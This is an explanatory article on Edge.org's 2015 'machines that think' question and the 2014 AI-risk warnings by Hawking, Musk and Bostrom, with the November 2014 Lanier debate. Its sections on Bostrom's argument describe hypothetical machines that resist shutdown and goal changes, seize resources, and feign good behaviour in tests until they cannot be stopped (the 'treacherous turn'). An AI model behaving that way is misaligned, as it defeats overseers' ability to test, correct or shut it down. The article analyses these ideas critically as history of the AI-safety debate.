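# The 2015 Edge question on thinking machines and the AI warnings of 2014–2015

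## What the Edge question was and what was published in 2015

For 2015, the literary agent John Brockman asked the contributors to his website, Edge.org, "What do you think about machines that think?" Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the page that went online in mid-January, contains 186 answers, most of them essays of a page or two. The contributors included physicists, psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, a few artists and a playwright. A minority had spent their careers on artificial intelligence (AI).

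Danger from AI had just become headline news. In early December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Scientific American soon counted Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among the "luminaries" speaking out about increasingly smart machines. Days before the answers appeared, the Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded in 2014, released an open letter on AI research. Brockman quotes Hawking in his preface to the answers, and the press quoted him too. When the Spanish newspaper El Mundo printed a selection of the answers on 18 January, it began with Hawking's warning and asked whether people should really be afraid.

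### Brockman, the Reality Club and the third culture

Brockman, born in Boston in 1941, earned a business degree at Columbia and then spent the mid-1960s producing film and performance events in New York. Edge's biography *John Brockman* traces his interest in thinking machines to those years, when the composer John Cage gave him a copy of *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines. In 1973 Brockman founded a literary agency, which came to specialise in serious nonfiction and books by scientists. Edge is a separate nonprofit, but the two overlap. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who answered the 2015 question, disclosed in a column about it that Brockman is her agent.

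The idea behind Edge came from the artist James Lee Byars. Around 1970 he planned to lock the hundred most brilliant minds in the world in a room and have them ask each other the questions they were asking themselves. He telephoned all hundred, and according to Edge, seventy hung up on him.

In 1981 Brockman and the physicist Heinz Pagels started something more workable, the Reality Club. It was an informal, invitation-only group that met in Chinese restaurants, artists' lofts and the offices of investment banks, where members presented unfinished work and expected the others to challenge it. In 1996 Brockman set up the Edge Foundation to carry the club on to the internet. (Edge's own pages disagree on whether the website opened that year or the next, and the 2015 preface moves the first meetings back to 1980.)

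This circle had long discussed AI. The preface mentions early conversations between Isaac Asimov and Pamela McCorduck, who had both published books about thinking machines. In the early 1980s Brockman also joined a private meeting with the leaders of Japan's Fifth Generation project. The project, a government programme to produce intelligent software, had alarmed American researchers. The American party of seven included Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two founders of AI research. McCorduck and the computer scientist Roger Schank were also in the party, and both wrote answers to the 2015 question.

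Brockman calls the people he gathers "the third culture". The phrase comes from C. P. Snow, the British author of *The Two Cultures* (1959), who complained that literary intellectuals and scientists did not talk to each other. In 1963 Snow predicted a third culture in which they would. Brockman borrowed the phrase for a 1991 essay but left the literary intellectuals out. In his version, scientists and "other thinkers in the empirical world" write directly for the general public and so take over the traditional intellectual's job of explaining who and what we are. He described traditional intellectuals as increasingly reactionary and often proudly ignorant of science.

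This theory of intellectual life also works as a rule for choosing contributors. Edge looks for people whose "creative work has expanded our notion of who and what we are", and Brockman adds that most of them are not famous. Edge does not select them for their knowledge of the year's topic, so a question about AI could go to a cosmologist or an archaeologist as readily as to someone who builds learning programs.

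### How an annual question works

The first annual question, in 1998, was "What questions are you asking yourself?" This was much like Byars's project, but without locking the participants in a room. Brockman later asked contributors for their dangerous ideas (2006), things people should worry about (2013) and scientific ideas ready for retirement (2014). The last question came in 2018. The format hardly changed over the years. Contributors answered a single question in short essays, which Edge published online each January and later collected in a book.

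In early 2014 Brockman described on Edge how he and his advisers come up with a question. Starting in late summer, he consults Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, Kevin Kelly, who helped to launch the magazine *Wired*, and the science historian George Dyson. They want a question whose answers they cannot predict. Brockman then solicits early responses from people who can "set a high bar", uses them to encourage the rest, and invites more people over weeks and months. Twice they threw away months of work because a better idea came up at the last minute. Kelly and Dyson also answered the 2015 question.

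It is unclear how widely early answers circulated that year. The AI researcher Omohundro (2015), in *Edge Essay*, a note on his own website, wrote that the contributors "did not see the other responses before submitting". If that was true of everyone, the collection is a set of separate opinions rather than a debate, which makes it a little more reasonable to count how many people took each side. The opinions were still not statistically independent, because the contributors answered the same prompt and had presumably read many of the same newspapers.

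Edge did not ask for a forecast, a probability or a yes-or-no answer. Sheizaf Rafaeli, an Israeli internet researcher, mentioned that Edge had told him to keep his answer short, but otherwise contributors answered as they liked. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote three sentences. He said he did not believe that thinking machines existed or were likely to exist in the foreseeable future. If he was wrong, he wrote, his thoughts on them were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question was irrelevant.

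Other answers on Edge varied widely in subject. Noga Arikha, of the Warburg Institute in London, argued that human thinking depends on having a body, with its hormones and emotions, and that machines would remain "occasional analogies for thought". The psychologist June Gruber and the philosopher Raul Saucedo made a related argument from research on emotion. They held that thought and feeling in people are a single process, and they saw no good evidence that machines have anything like it. The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery, by contrast, took machine intelligence for granted. She described the social skills a useful machine would need, beginning with telling friends from strangers and predicting how different kinds of people behave, and noted that these skills soon start to look like the racism and sexism its makers wanted to leave out. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders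 of the AI company DeepMind, reported on the state of their field. They called safety and ethics important and said that human-level AI was not imminent.

Anyone counting the contributors who were afraid of AI has to decide how to treat the essays about other subjects.

Brockman usually published the book a little over a year after the website version, but this time the gap was shorter. A paperback, *What to Think About Machines That Think*, was out by October 2015, when The Marginalian (2015) recommended it. Maria Popova, who writes that site, contributed to the book.

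### The size of the collection

Edge's own figures are 186 responses and 131,500 words, which works out at about 700 words each. Other pages give other numbers, and most of the differences have dull explanations:

- Gizmodo's *Edge Asks The Intellects* has 182 responses in its first paragraph and 186 in its last line. Probably Edge was still adding answers when the article went up.
- *187 Big Thinkers Answer the Question* (2015), a blog's copy of an item from the website Open Culture, has 187. That is also what one gets by counting the entries in Edge's list. The last entry belongs to Katinka Matson, the artist and literary agent who co-founded Edge and is married to Brockman, so 186 may be the total without her.
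- The Marginalian has 192, which is a count of people. Three of the essays have two authors and the DeepMind essay has three, so 187 entries make 192 contributors, and Edge lists 192 names with their job titles.

Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking and several of whose board members and fellows contributed, settled for "more than 186".

The number of people Brockman invited is less certain than the number of answers published. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, who contributed, wrote in February 2015 that Brockman sends the question to about 200 thinkers every year. If so, nearly everyone replied. But this is a contributor's round figure, and it is so close to the number of published answers that Livio may have been thinking of those.

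### Superintelligence and existential risk

The preface uses two terms that had only recently reached the newspapers. One is *superintelligence*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Even the strongest chess program does not qualify, because it beats people at only one thing. The definition concerns what a system can do, so it leaves open whether the system is conscious or "really" thinks.

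An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future potential. The latter covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A war that killed a hundred million people would not count if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

Someone can accept that superintelligence is possible without thinking that it poses an existential risk, or believe neither and still worry a good deal about AI, for instance about jobs or weapons.

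### April 2014 to January 2015

The first of the 2014 warnings was *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, which Hawking (2014) wrote with Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They used the release of the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence* to argue that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". On 1 May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published a version of the same argument, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in the British newspaper The Independent. Hawking did not contribute to the Edge collection, but his three co-authors did.

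| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April 2014 | Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek publish their article on superintelligent machines |
| 1 May 2014 | The Independent prints a version of it |
| July 2014 | Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears in Britain |
| Early August 2014 | Musk writes on Twitter that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk, speaking at MIT, compares work on AI to summoning a demon |
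| 14 November 2014 | Edge publishes "The Myth of AI", a conversation with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier |
| 2 December 2014 | The BBC broadcasts Hawking's warning |
| December 2014 | Brockman words the preface to the 2015 question |
| 2–5 January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a meeting on AI safety in Puerto Rico |
| 11 January 2015 | The institute releases its open letter |
| 15 January 2015 | The institute announces a $10 million donation from Musk |
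| By 16 January 2015 | Edge publishes the answers |

### Two questions about the collection

Someone reading the table quickly might think that Hawking gave his warning and Edge then asked people what they thought of it. Rafaeli described it that way at the time, writing that Brockman had called on 180 intellectuals to give an opinion on the question Hawking had been talking about.

The timing allows other readings. On Brockman's usual schedule, work on the 2015 question would have begun in late summer 2014, soon after Bostrom's book and well before Hawking's interview. But Brockman had twice dropped a question at the last minute, so he may have chosen this one later. In one of the press items that Edge collected, Livio recalls that he was already thinking about Hawking's remarks when the question reached him, which would put its arrival after 2 December. Bostrom wrote in his answer that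 the first large meeting on a research agenda for AI safety would "just have taken place" by the time anyone read it, so he must have finished before the meeting ended. At least some of the answers therefore probably date from the few weeks around the New Year. The contributors could have been reacting to Hawking and Musk, to the argument that Edge had published in November, or to a conversation that had been going on around Brockman for more than thirty years.

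The second is whose opinion the collection records. *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015), a digest for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, called the contributors "public intellectuals". The University of Vermont, one of whose roboticists contributed, called them "luminaries and Nobel Prize winners". Such labels encourage readers to treat the collection as elite opinion, but the elite could mean public intellectuals, AI researchers or the heads of technology companies, and there is no reason to assume that these three groups agreed. Brockman chose whom to ask from a circle he had been building since 1981, so the contributors could easily differ systematically from the group that readers take them to represent, a problem known as selection bias.

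## The warnings of 2014: Bostrom's book, Hawking and Musk

Most of the 2014 warnings were a few sentences long, given in a tweet, an interview or a remark after a lecture. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in Britain on 3 July, made the fullest case for taking them seriously. Bostrom (2012) had already defended the two central claims of its argument in *The Superintelligent Will*, and he credited Omohundro, who later answered the Edge question, with two pioneering papers on the subject from 2008. Hawking and Musk could therefore have met the argument before July, and both had given their first warnings by then.

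### The argument of *Superintelligence*

The main argument has four steps:

1. A machine could surpass people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. It might do so quickly, because a machine that is good at designing machines could improve itself.
2. Such a machine could have almost any final goal.
3. For most final goals, it would have reasons to keep itself running, to keep its goal unchanged and to gather resources.
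4. Once it was powerful enough, people might find it impossible to correct.

Bostrom calls the claim about goals the *orthogonality thesis*. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, where nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and this skill can serve any goal. A highly intelligent machine could have the goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

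Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent machine might not reject counting sand as pointless. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at making plans, and planning is what would make a machine powerful. The thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a machine with a harmful goal.

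The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the claim that very different goals lead to similar behaviour. A sand-counting machine would count less sand if somebody switched it off or gave it a different goal, so it would have a reason to prevent both, even if it didn't fear death. Extra computers and energy would help it count more. In the book Bostrom adds that human beings contain useful atoms and depend on resources that the machine could use for other things. None of this requires the machine to hate anybody. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's term "AI drives" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a goal without one, as most do when they file their tax returns to stay out of trouble. He also allows exceptions. For instance, a machine might change its own goal to convince a partner that it will keep a bargain.

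The claim about correction is aimed at people who would simply test the machine first. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the machine is weak, the best it can do is give helpful answers and earn money, so it passes every test. Then it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more effective. Another machine might deliberately behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls either case a *treacherous turn*. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* (2014), a review of the book for Reason, Ronald Bailey inferred that developers would get only one chance to give the machine the right aims.

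This is also where the argument is hardest to check. If a dangerous machine would do as well in tests as a safe one, no number of good results can show that a machine is safe, and any system could fall under the same suspicion. Bostrom's conclusion also depends on the first superintelligence getting so far ahead that neither people nor rival machines could restrain it. He argues for this separately, but someone who expects many machines of roughly equal ability could accept everything he says about goals and still reject his conclusion.

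Bostrom's conclusion is conditional even if every step of the argument holds. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map on the website of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes an explosion in machine intelligence as "a serious possibility" and existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of it. "Default" here means what happens if nobody first finds a way to control the machine, and much of the book is about finding one. On the day the book was released, the Oxford Martin School (2014), part of Bostrom's university, stressed that people have one advantage over a superintelligence: "we get to make the first move".

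On his website, Bostrom calls the book a "surprise New York Times bestseller". It ranked seventeenth on the newspaper's list of best-selling science books for August 2014, a more specialised list than the phrase suggests. Musk recommended the book that month. Its official American publication date was 1 September, so some readers must have got it early.

### The first warnings, April to June

The article that Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published in April and May is the most careful of the warnings. In The Independent's version, they began with the benefits, which they hoped would include an end to war, disease and poverty. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They then discussed the risks in chronological order, beginning with autonomous weapons, followed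 by economic upheaval.

They turned to superhuman machines only after that. They argued that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles into something that computes better than a brain. They also cited Irving Good, who pointed out in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all".

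The article covers the beginning and end of Bostrom's argument but leaves out the middle. It says that machines might out-invent and out-manipulate people, but not why they would use those abilities to do harm. At the end, the four asked only for more research, and compared the general lack of concern to getting a message from aliens who will arrive in a few decades and replying that we'll leave the lights on.

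Wei's blog post *We should take Skynet seriously*, which quoted the April version, took its title from the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The only film mentioned in The Independent's version is *Transcendence*.

Musk himself brought up *Terminator* in a CNBC interview, which Weiss (2014) dates to 17 June in *Elon Musk*, a report for Entrepreneur. Asked about his stake in Vicarious, an AI company, Musk replied that he had also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and that he wanted to keep an eye on AI more than to make a return, because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome. He then mentioned the film. When one of the interviewers asked which dangers he could do something about, he answered, "I don't know", though he also said, as Fortune (2017) later recalled, that "we should try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad". The interviewers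 suggested escaping to Mars, and Musk said that the AI would chase people there pretty quickly.

Readers of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, discussed the transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*. One commenter thought *The Terminator* did damage by making people afraid of an evil machine, because clever listeners see that this fear is silly and conclude that there are no better arguments. The commenter had thought this way until reading about the paperclip machine. Another reader took Musk to mean only that AI could have dangers nobody expected. This fits the transcript, where Musk went on to say that the people in the film had not expected a "Terminator"-like outcome either. Others defended the film on the grounds that Skynet attacks after its operators try to switch it off, which is fairly close to Bostrom's point about self-preservation.

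Hawking returned to the subject in June, when he told the comedian John Oliver on HBO that AI "could be a real danger in the not-too-distant future", according to International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* (2014).

### Musk from August to October

Musk's tweet is the only one of these statements that names Bostrom's book. Live Science's *Elon Musk* dates the tweet to 2 August, while International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk* (2014) shows it dated 3 August, presumably because of the time difference. Musk called *Superintelligence* worth reading, said that people needed to be "super careful with AI", and added, "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* (2014) noted that he also suggested James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. The tweet contains no argument of its own. It compares AI with nuclear weapons in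 how much harm it could do, but "potentially" leaves open how likely that harm is.

In early October Musk made an argument much closer to Bostrom's. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, reported Musk's conversation with the writer Walter Isaacson at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco. Musk worried about a machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement", meaning that it keeps getting better at improving itself, whose "utility function" (a formal description of its goals) was bad for humanity. His example, which made the audience laugh, was a program for getting rid of spam that determines the best way is to get rid of people.

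Musk's spam filter example was a joke, but it shows how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster without any malice. It also made for a ridiculous headline. Geier's article opens with films in which machines become sentient and decide to wipe people out, although Musk's spam filter is not hostile and does not have to be sentient.

A few weeks later, on 24 October, Musk made the remark that became famous. He was giving a talk at MIT, mostly about his rocket company SpaceX, and took a question about AI. According to the transcript in Electrek's *Elon Musk* (2014), he said that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He compared people who develop AI to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. When someone asked whether this meant there would be no HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space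 Odyssey*, on the way to Mars, Musk answered that HAL would be a puppy by comparison.

The transcripts differ on one sentence. In Electrek's, Musk says that "increasingly scientists think" there should be some regulatory oversight. In Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014), he says "I'm increasingly inclined to think" there should be. Slashdot's wording is probably right, because the two phrases sound alike and nothing else in the answer is about what scientists believe. The difference matters a little because Electrek's wording attributes Musk's personal view to scientists.

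Journalists preferred Musk's comparison of AI to a demon, which appeared in the headline of Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014), among others. A Slashdot reader mockingly asked why anyone should fear powerful computers just because Mickey Mouse once lost control of some brooms. But the enchanted brooms would have been a better comparison than Musk's, because they do exactly what Mickey told them to do and he cannot make them stop.

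By this time, according to Electrek, Musk was bringing up AI at "just about every opportunity". In mid-November he left a comment on Edge, then deleted it.

### Hawking's answer and the headline

Hawking's BBC interview of 2 December was supposed to be about his new communication system. Intel had developed it with help from Swiftkey, a British company whose software learned how Hawking wrote and suggested his next word. Since this was a basic form of AI, the BBC's Rory Cellan-Jones asked him about AI in general.

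AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) gives Hawking's answer at length. He said the "primitive forms" of AI that already existed had turned out to be very useful, but he thought "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." His reason was that once people had developed AI, it would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete and would be superseded".

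The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, quotes his sentence about the end of the human race without "But I think", so it looks like a complete statement. The report paraphrases his praise for existing AI several paragraphs later. Its first sentence has Hawking saying that "efforts to create thinking machines pose a threat to our very existence", while the headline uses only the term "artificial intelligence".

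Hawking had distinguished the AI he was using, which he liked, from full AI, which did not exist. The headline's term, "artificial intelligence", covers both, though the headline does keep the word "could". Hawking was describing what might happen if full AI were ever finished, but the article's opening sentence presents the attempt to build it as the threat. The BBC updated the article about four hours later without changing the headline or the opening. Hawking did not use the phrase "thinking machines" in this answer. It is close to the wording of the Edge question, though people had been using it for decades.

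The Independent's December report, *Stephen Hawking*, began with machines that "pose a threat to our very existence". Associated Press' *Hawking* (2014), a short news story, also led with extinction, but its next paragraph kept Hawking's points that primitive AI had proved useful and that the danger would come if the technology surpassed humans.

Still, journalists were not responsible for most of the omissions. The table compares Hawking's and Musk's own statements with the four steps of Bostrom's argument.

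| Statement | Machines could surpass people | They could have almost any goal | Most goals favour survival and resources | People might be unable to correct them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors, April and May | Yes | No | No | Yes, as an open question |
| Musk on CNBC, 17 June | Implied | Hinted at: the makers did not expect the result | No | Hinted at |
| Musk's tweet, 2 August | No | No | No | No |
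| Musk in San Francisco, early October | Yes | Yes | In part: killing people is a means to an end | No |
| Musk at MIT, 24 October | Implied | No | No | Yes, as a metaphor |
| Hawking on the BBC, 2 December | Yes | No | No | Implied |

The claims about goals and what most goals have in common, which explain why a machine without ill will might harm people, are nearly absent. Hawking instead described competition between species. A year later The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described Bostrom's own fears "in their simplest form" as evolutionary, and reported that he sometimes compares people with gorillas, whose survival now depends on us. So Hawking did not misrepresent the worry, but he gave only the outcome of the competition with the word "superseded" and left the audience to imagine the machine's motives. AFP compared his scenario to *Terminator*, and the BBC illustrated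 its follow-up with a picture of Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Noema ran an interview with Bostrom about the book under the headline *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. He told the interviewer that a sane and well-organised humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely. That was conditional advice, but the interviewer also reported that Bostrom thought catastrophe was the more likely outcome as things stood, so the headline was less unfair than it looks.

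### Why physicists and an entrepreneur

In May 2014 the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their article in The Independent names the centre and Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute among four nonprofit institutes doing serious research on the problem. The biographical note lists the authors' university posts, prizes and books, but not these connections. The article was partly an appeal for organisations that its authors were helping to run, though this does not make its argument any worse.

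Physics also gave them some relevant authority, since a physicist can reasonably be asked whether the laws of nature allow a machine to outthink a brain. Hawking still relied on this point in October 2016, when he helped to open an AI research centre in Cambridge and said he saw "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, as reported in BBC's *Stephen Hawking - will AI kill or save humankind?* (2016). A career in cosmology is less help in judging how soon such a machine might arrive or whether its makers could give it safe goals.

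The message's four authors included an AI expert, Russell, who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook of the field. The Independent put only Hawking's name in the headline.

Fame probably explains much of the rest. Neither Hawking nor Musk had to arrange an event about AI in order to get a hearing. The BBC was interviewing Hawking about his typing software, CNBC wanted to know about Musk's investments, and the audience at MIT had come to hear about rockets. Musk had the further advantage of having put money into the technology he was criticising, so nobody could easily dismiss him as an enemy of progress. The Electrek blogger found it "a bit rattling" that the fear came from a man who had "seen and executed the future better than almost anyone", though he also hoped that Musk had just read too much science fiction. (Musk had told Isaacson that he possibly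 did.)

### What AI researchers objected to

The researchers whom journalists approached in December mostly welcomed Hawking's remarks and disagreed about the timing. BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* (2014), Cellan-Jones's follow-up, quotes Ben Medlock, a computer scientist and co-founder of Swiftkey. Medlock said that people working in AI had a responsibility to think about all the consequences. But he also said that the field's founders, including Alan Turing, had been far too optimistic about what they could achieve, and that people "dramatically underestimate the complexity of the natural world and the human mind". He advised taking talk of imminent full AI "with a big pinch of salt". David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, was glad that someone as credible as Hawking had raised the issue, and wrote a reply for The Conversation's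 *Is Stephen Hawking right?* (2014).

Hawking and his co-authors had already tried to answer the objection about timing by comparing AI to an alien message. If something that powerful is due in a few decades, people should start preparing now. But the comparison assumes that the message has arrived and includes a date, which is the assumption Medlock doubted. Someone who thinks full AI might be centuries away has no particular reason to accept the analogy, and it adds little for people who already think AI might be thirty years away.

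The BBC's main report contrasts Hawking with the "less pessimistic" Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would help to solve many of the world's problems. But he also expected full AI within a few decades, and said we cannot know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us without limit, ignore us or "conceivably" destroy us. He was betting on a good outcome, but he was not far from Hawking on the facts, since Hawking had only said that a terrible outcome was possible.

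Some people thought the discussion focused on the wrong risks. Alex Leveringhaus, an Oxford moral philosopher and the lead author of a report on robotic weapons, was more concerned about removing humans from decisions to kill. Medlock asked how a driverless car should choose between its passenger and a pedestrian. The spring article had begun its list of risks with weapons and jobs, but by December few people were quoting that part. Margaret Boden, who had worked on AI for more than fifty years, made a similar point at the 2016 opening in Cambridge. She had long seen the need for the debate, but she was scared by the use of robots to look after elderly people and not worried about imminent extinction.

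None of these replies addresses the claim that an intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, or the claim that most goals would give it reasons to resist being switched off. Medlock and Carpenter were answering Hawking, who had not mentioned either claim.

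## The argument on Edge in November 2014

Both claims had come up on Edge more than two weeks before Hawking spoke to the BBC. On 14 November 2014 Edge published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and Brockman invited people from his circle to comment. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) called the fear of intelligent machines a distraction and argued that the idea of AI was itself doing harm. Several of the eighteen commentators listed by Edge argued more with the people who were worried about AI than with Lanier, and Musk briefly appeared in the discussion.

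### How the talk came about

Lanier visited Brockman in San Francisco on what must have been the weekend of 8 and 9 November. He had been reading about Musk's and Hawking's remarks on AI, and he talked for an hour without interruption. The only report of these remarks that Brockman cites is a CNBC article of 21 June, nearly five months earlier. Hawking did not make his remark about the end of the human race until three weeks after the visit. Lanier was therefore responding to the summer's warnings, and perhaps also to Musk's talk of demons in October.

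As Lanier was leaving, John Markoff of The New York Times arrived. When he heard what Lanier and Brockman had been discussing, he told Brockman to read his article the following week. It appeared on the front page as "Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill".

Brockman told this story in his introduction and played down the novelty of the subject. The cosmologist Martin Rees had covered similar ground in his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, as had the computer scientist Bill Joy in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 Wired article about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Brockman thought these topics were "back on the table again" partly because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He asked for comments of up to 500 words and said they need not be limited to Lanier's piece. The introduction mentions Bostrom, Rees and Hawking, the same three people Brockman cites at the start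 of his preface to the January answers.

The philosopher John Searle was another sceptic that autumn, and had written about the subject in The New York Review of Books in October. *Is AI a Myth* (2014), a post on the blog Utopia or Dystopia from the end of November, grouped him with Lanier, though the two men made different objections. Searle is famous for the Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that a computer could be very clever without understanding anything. This argument does little to answer Bostrom, who worried about what machines could do, whether or not they understood it.

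### Lanier's case against the myth

Lanier thinks people use "AI" for two things that need separate names. One is a set of techniques, such as programs that recognise faces. He likes these, and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought to get into that business. The other is a story in which the techniques lead to a new form of life that is superior to people and takes over. This story thrills some people and horrifies others. Lanier put Musk and Hawking among the horrified and described them as demanding that somebody stop the machines. This was unfair, since Hawking and his co-authors had asked for research and Musk for some regulatory oversight.

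Lanier compares the story to a religion, saying that technically minded people reject traditional beliefs and then rebuild them, complete with an end of days and a supreme being whom everyone must revere. The resemblance doesn't show whether the story is true, because a forecast can sound like a prophecy and still be right. His argument from neuroscience is better. Nobody knows how the brain represents most kinds of thought, so nobody knows how far away a thinking machine is, and fast progress is little help in predicting when one will arrive. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, though it leaves open whether thinking machines will come eventually.

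Lanier's comparison with religion is more useful when he asks who benefits. People who thought they were building a pyramid for a god were in practice working for an elite. His modern example is automatic translation. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere found that they could translate new documents by matching them phrase by phrase against an enormous collection of existing translations.

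The examples come from human translators. Slang and current events change daily, so the companies have to keep gathering new examples, which they take from millions of people who neither know about it nor get paid. Translators earn less and less. Lanier rejects the usual comparison with makers of buggy whips. The car made them unnecessary, but the translation service would stop working properly if the translators gave up. He also rejects the reply that translators are paid in free online services. Free services cannot be saved up, so somebody who lives on them is like a musician who has to play every night and earns nothing when ill.

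Lanier sees a related problem in programs that recommend films, books and romantic partners. Such a program learns from people's choices, but those people have been choosing from what it recommended. Somebody would have to observe people who had never received its recommendations to find out whether they are any good, and hardly any such people are left. Lanier expects the result to be "mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet". He also blames the story for AI winters, the periods when disappointment over researchers' excessive promises wrecked their funding and careers.

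Companies could be exploiting translators even if Bostrom is right that superintelligence is possible. To connect the two issues, Lanier has to show that the story about AI is what lets companies avoid paying translators, and he offers little evidence for this beyond the comparison with the pyramids. A company that can get its data for free has an obvious reason to do so, whatever its customers believe about AI.

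### Whether the danger lies in the actuator

Late in the talk, Lanier uses a thought experiment to discuss the end of civilisation. Suppose somebody works out how to 3D-print a cheap little drone that can fly up to a person and kill them. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists print large numbers of these drones and start killing people at random. In another, an AI program takes over the printers and does the same thing. Lanier thinks it doesn't matter which happens, because the harm comes from the *actuator*, the part of a system that acts on the physical world, in this case the drone. Even drones that flew about at random would be deadly if there were enough of them.

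Lanier concludes that society has to find a way to stop killer drones from spreading. He thinks people in technology talk about AI in order to avoid this unpleasant political problem. He adds that no algorithm is good enough to run the drones "for the time being".

Lanier's argument is sensible for the drones he describes, since a law that kept them out of circulation would protect people from both terrorists and software. But he stipulated that the AI does the same thing as the teenagers, so the AI makes no difference in his example. Bostrom was worried about a machine that could do what teenagers can't, such as invent a new weapon or obtain one that people had tried to keep from it.

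Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar objection in a note to MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He compared Lanier's claim to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their superior intelligence, even though chimpanzees also have good hands.

Stuart Russell, who also commented on Edge, pointed out that a machine connected to the internet would have access to billions of screens and most of our infrastructure. On this view, the actuators are already everywhere, and most are things nobody would want to ban. Muehlhauser, arguing against another commentator, mentions a case that also fits here. Automated trading programs nearly bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital faster than any human could react. They did it by placing orders, so restricting dangerous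 hardware would not have helped.

Lanier could answer that a connection to a stock exchange is an actuator too. But if the term covers stock exchanges, screens and power grids, then controlling the actuators means controlling nearly everything a computer is attached to, and it seems easier to ask about the program's goals. Markoff's headline that week was about bombs that pick whom to kill, and Lanier considered the picking unimportant.

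### Pinker, Kelly and Smolin

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that stories about a machine takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human tyrants, he argued, want power because of how natural selection shaped our species. He saw no reason why a superhumanly intelligent robot, which would have no such history, would want to depose its masters.

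In his reply, published on 18 November, Muehlhauser was pleased that Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Pinker and Bostrom drew opposite conclusions from it. Pinker reasoned that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, so there is no particular reason to expect one. Bostrom reasoned that intelligence does not bring good goals either, and that power is useful for most other goals. Muehlhauser gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and which would remove people because they can build bombs and rival AIs.

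This answers Pinker's question about motive, but it relies on a goal that can never be completed and a machine strong enough to win. Muehlhauser knew readers would ask about more modest goals and referred them to chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*.

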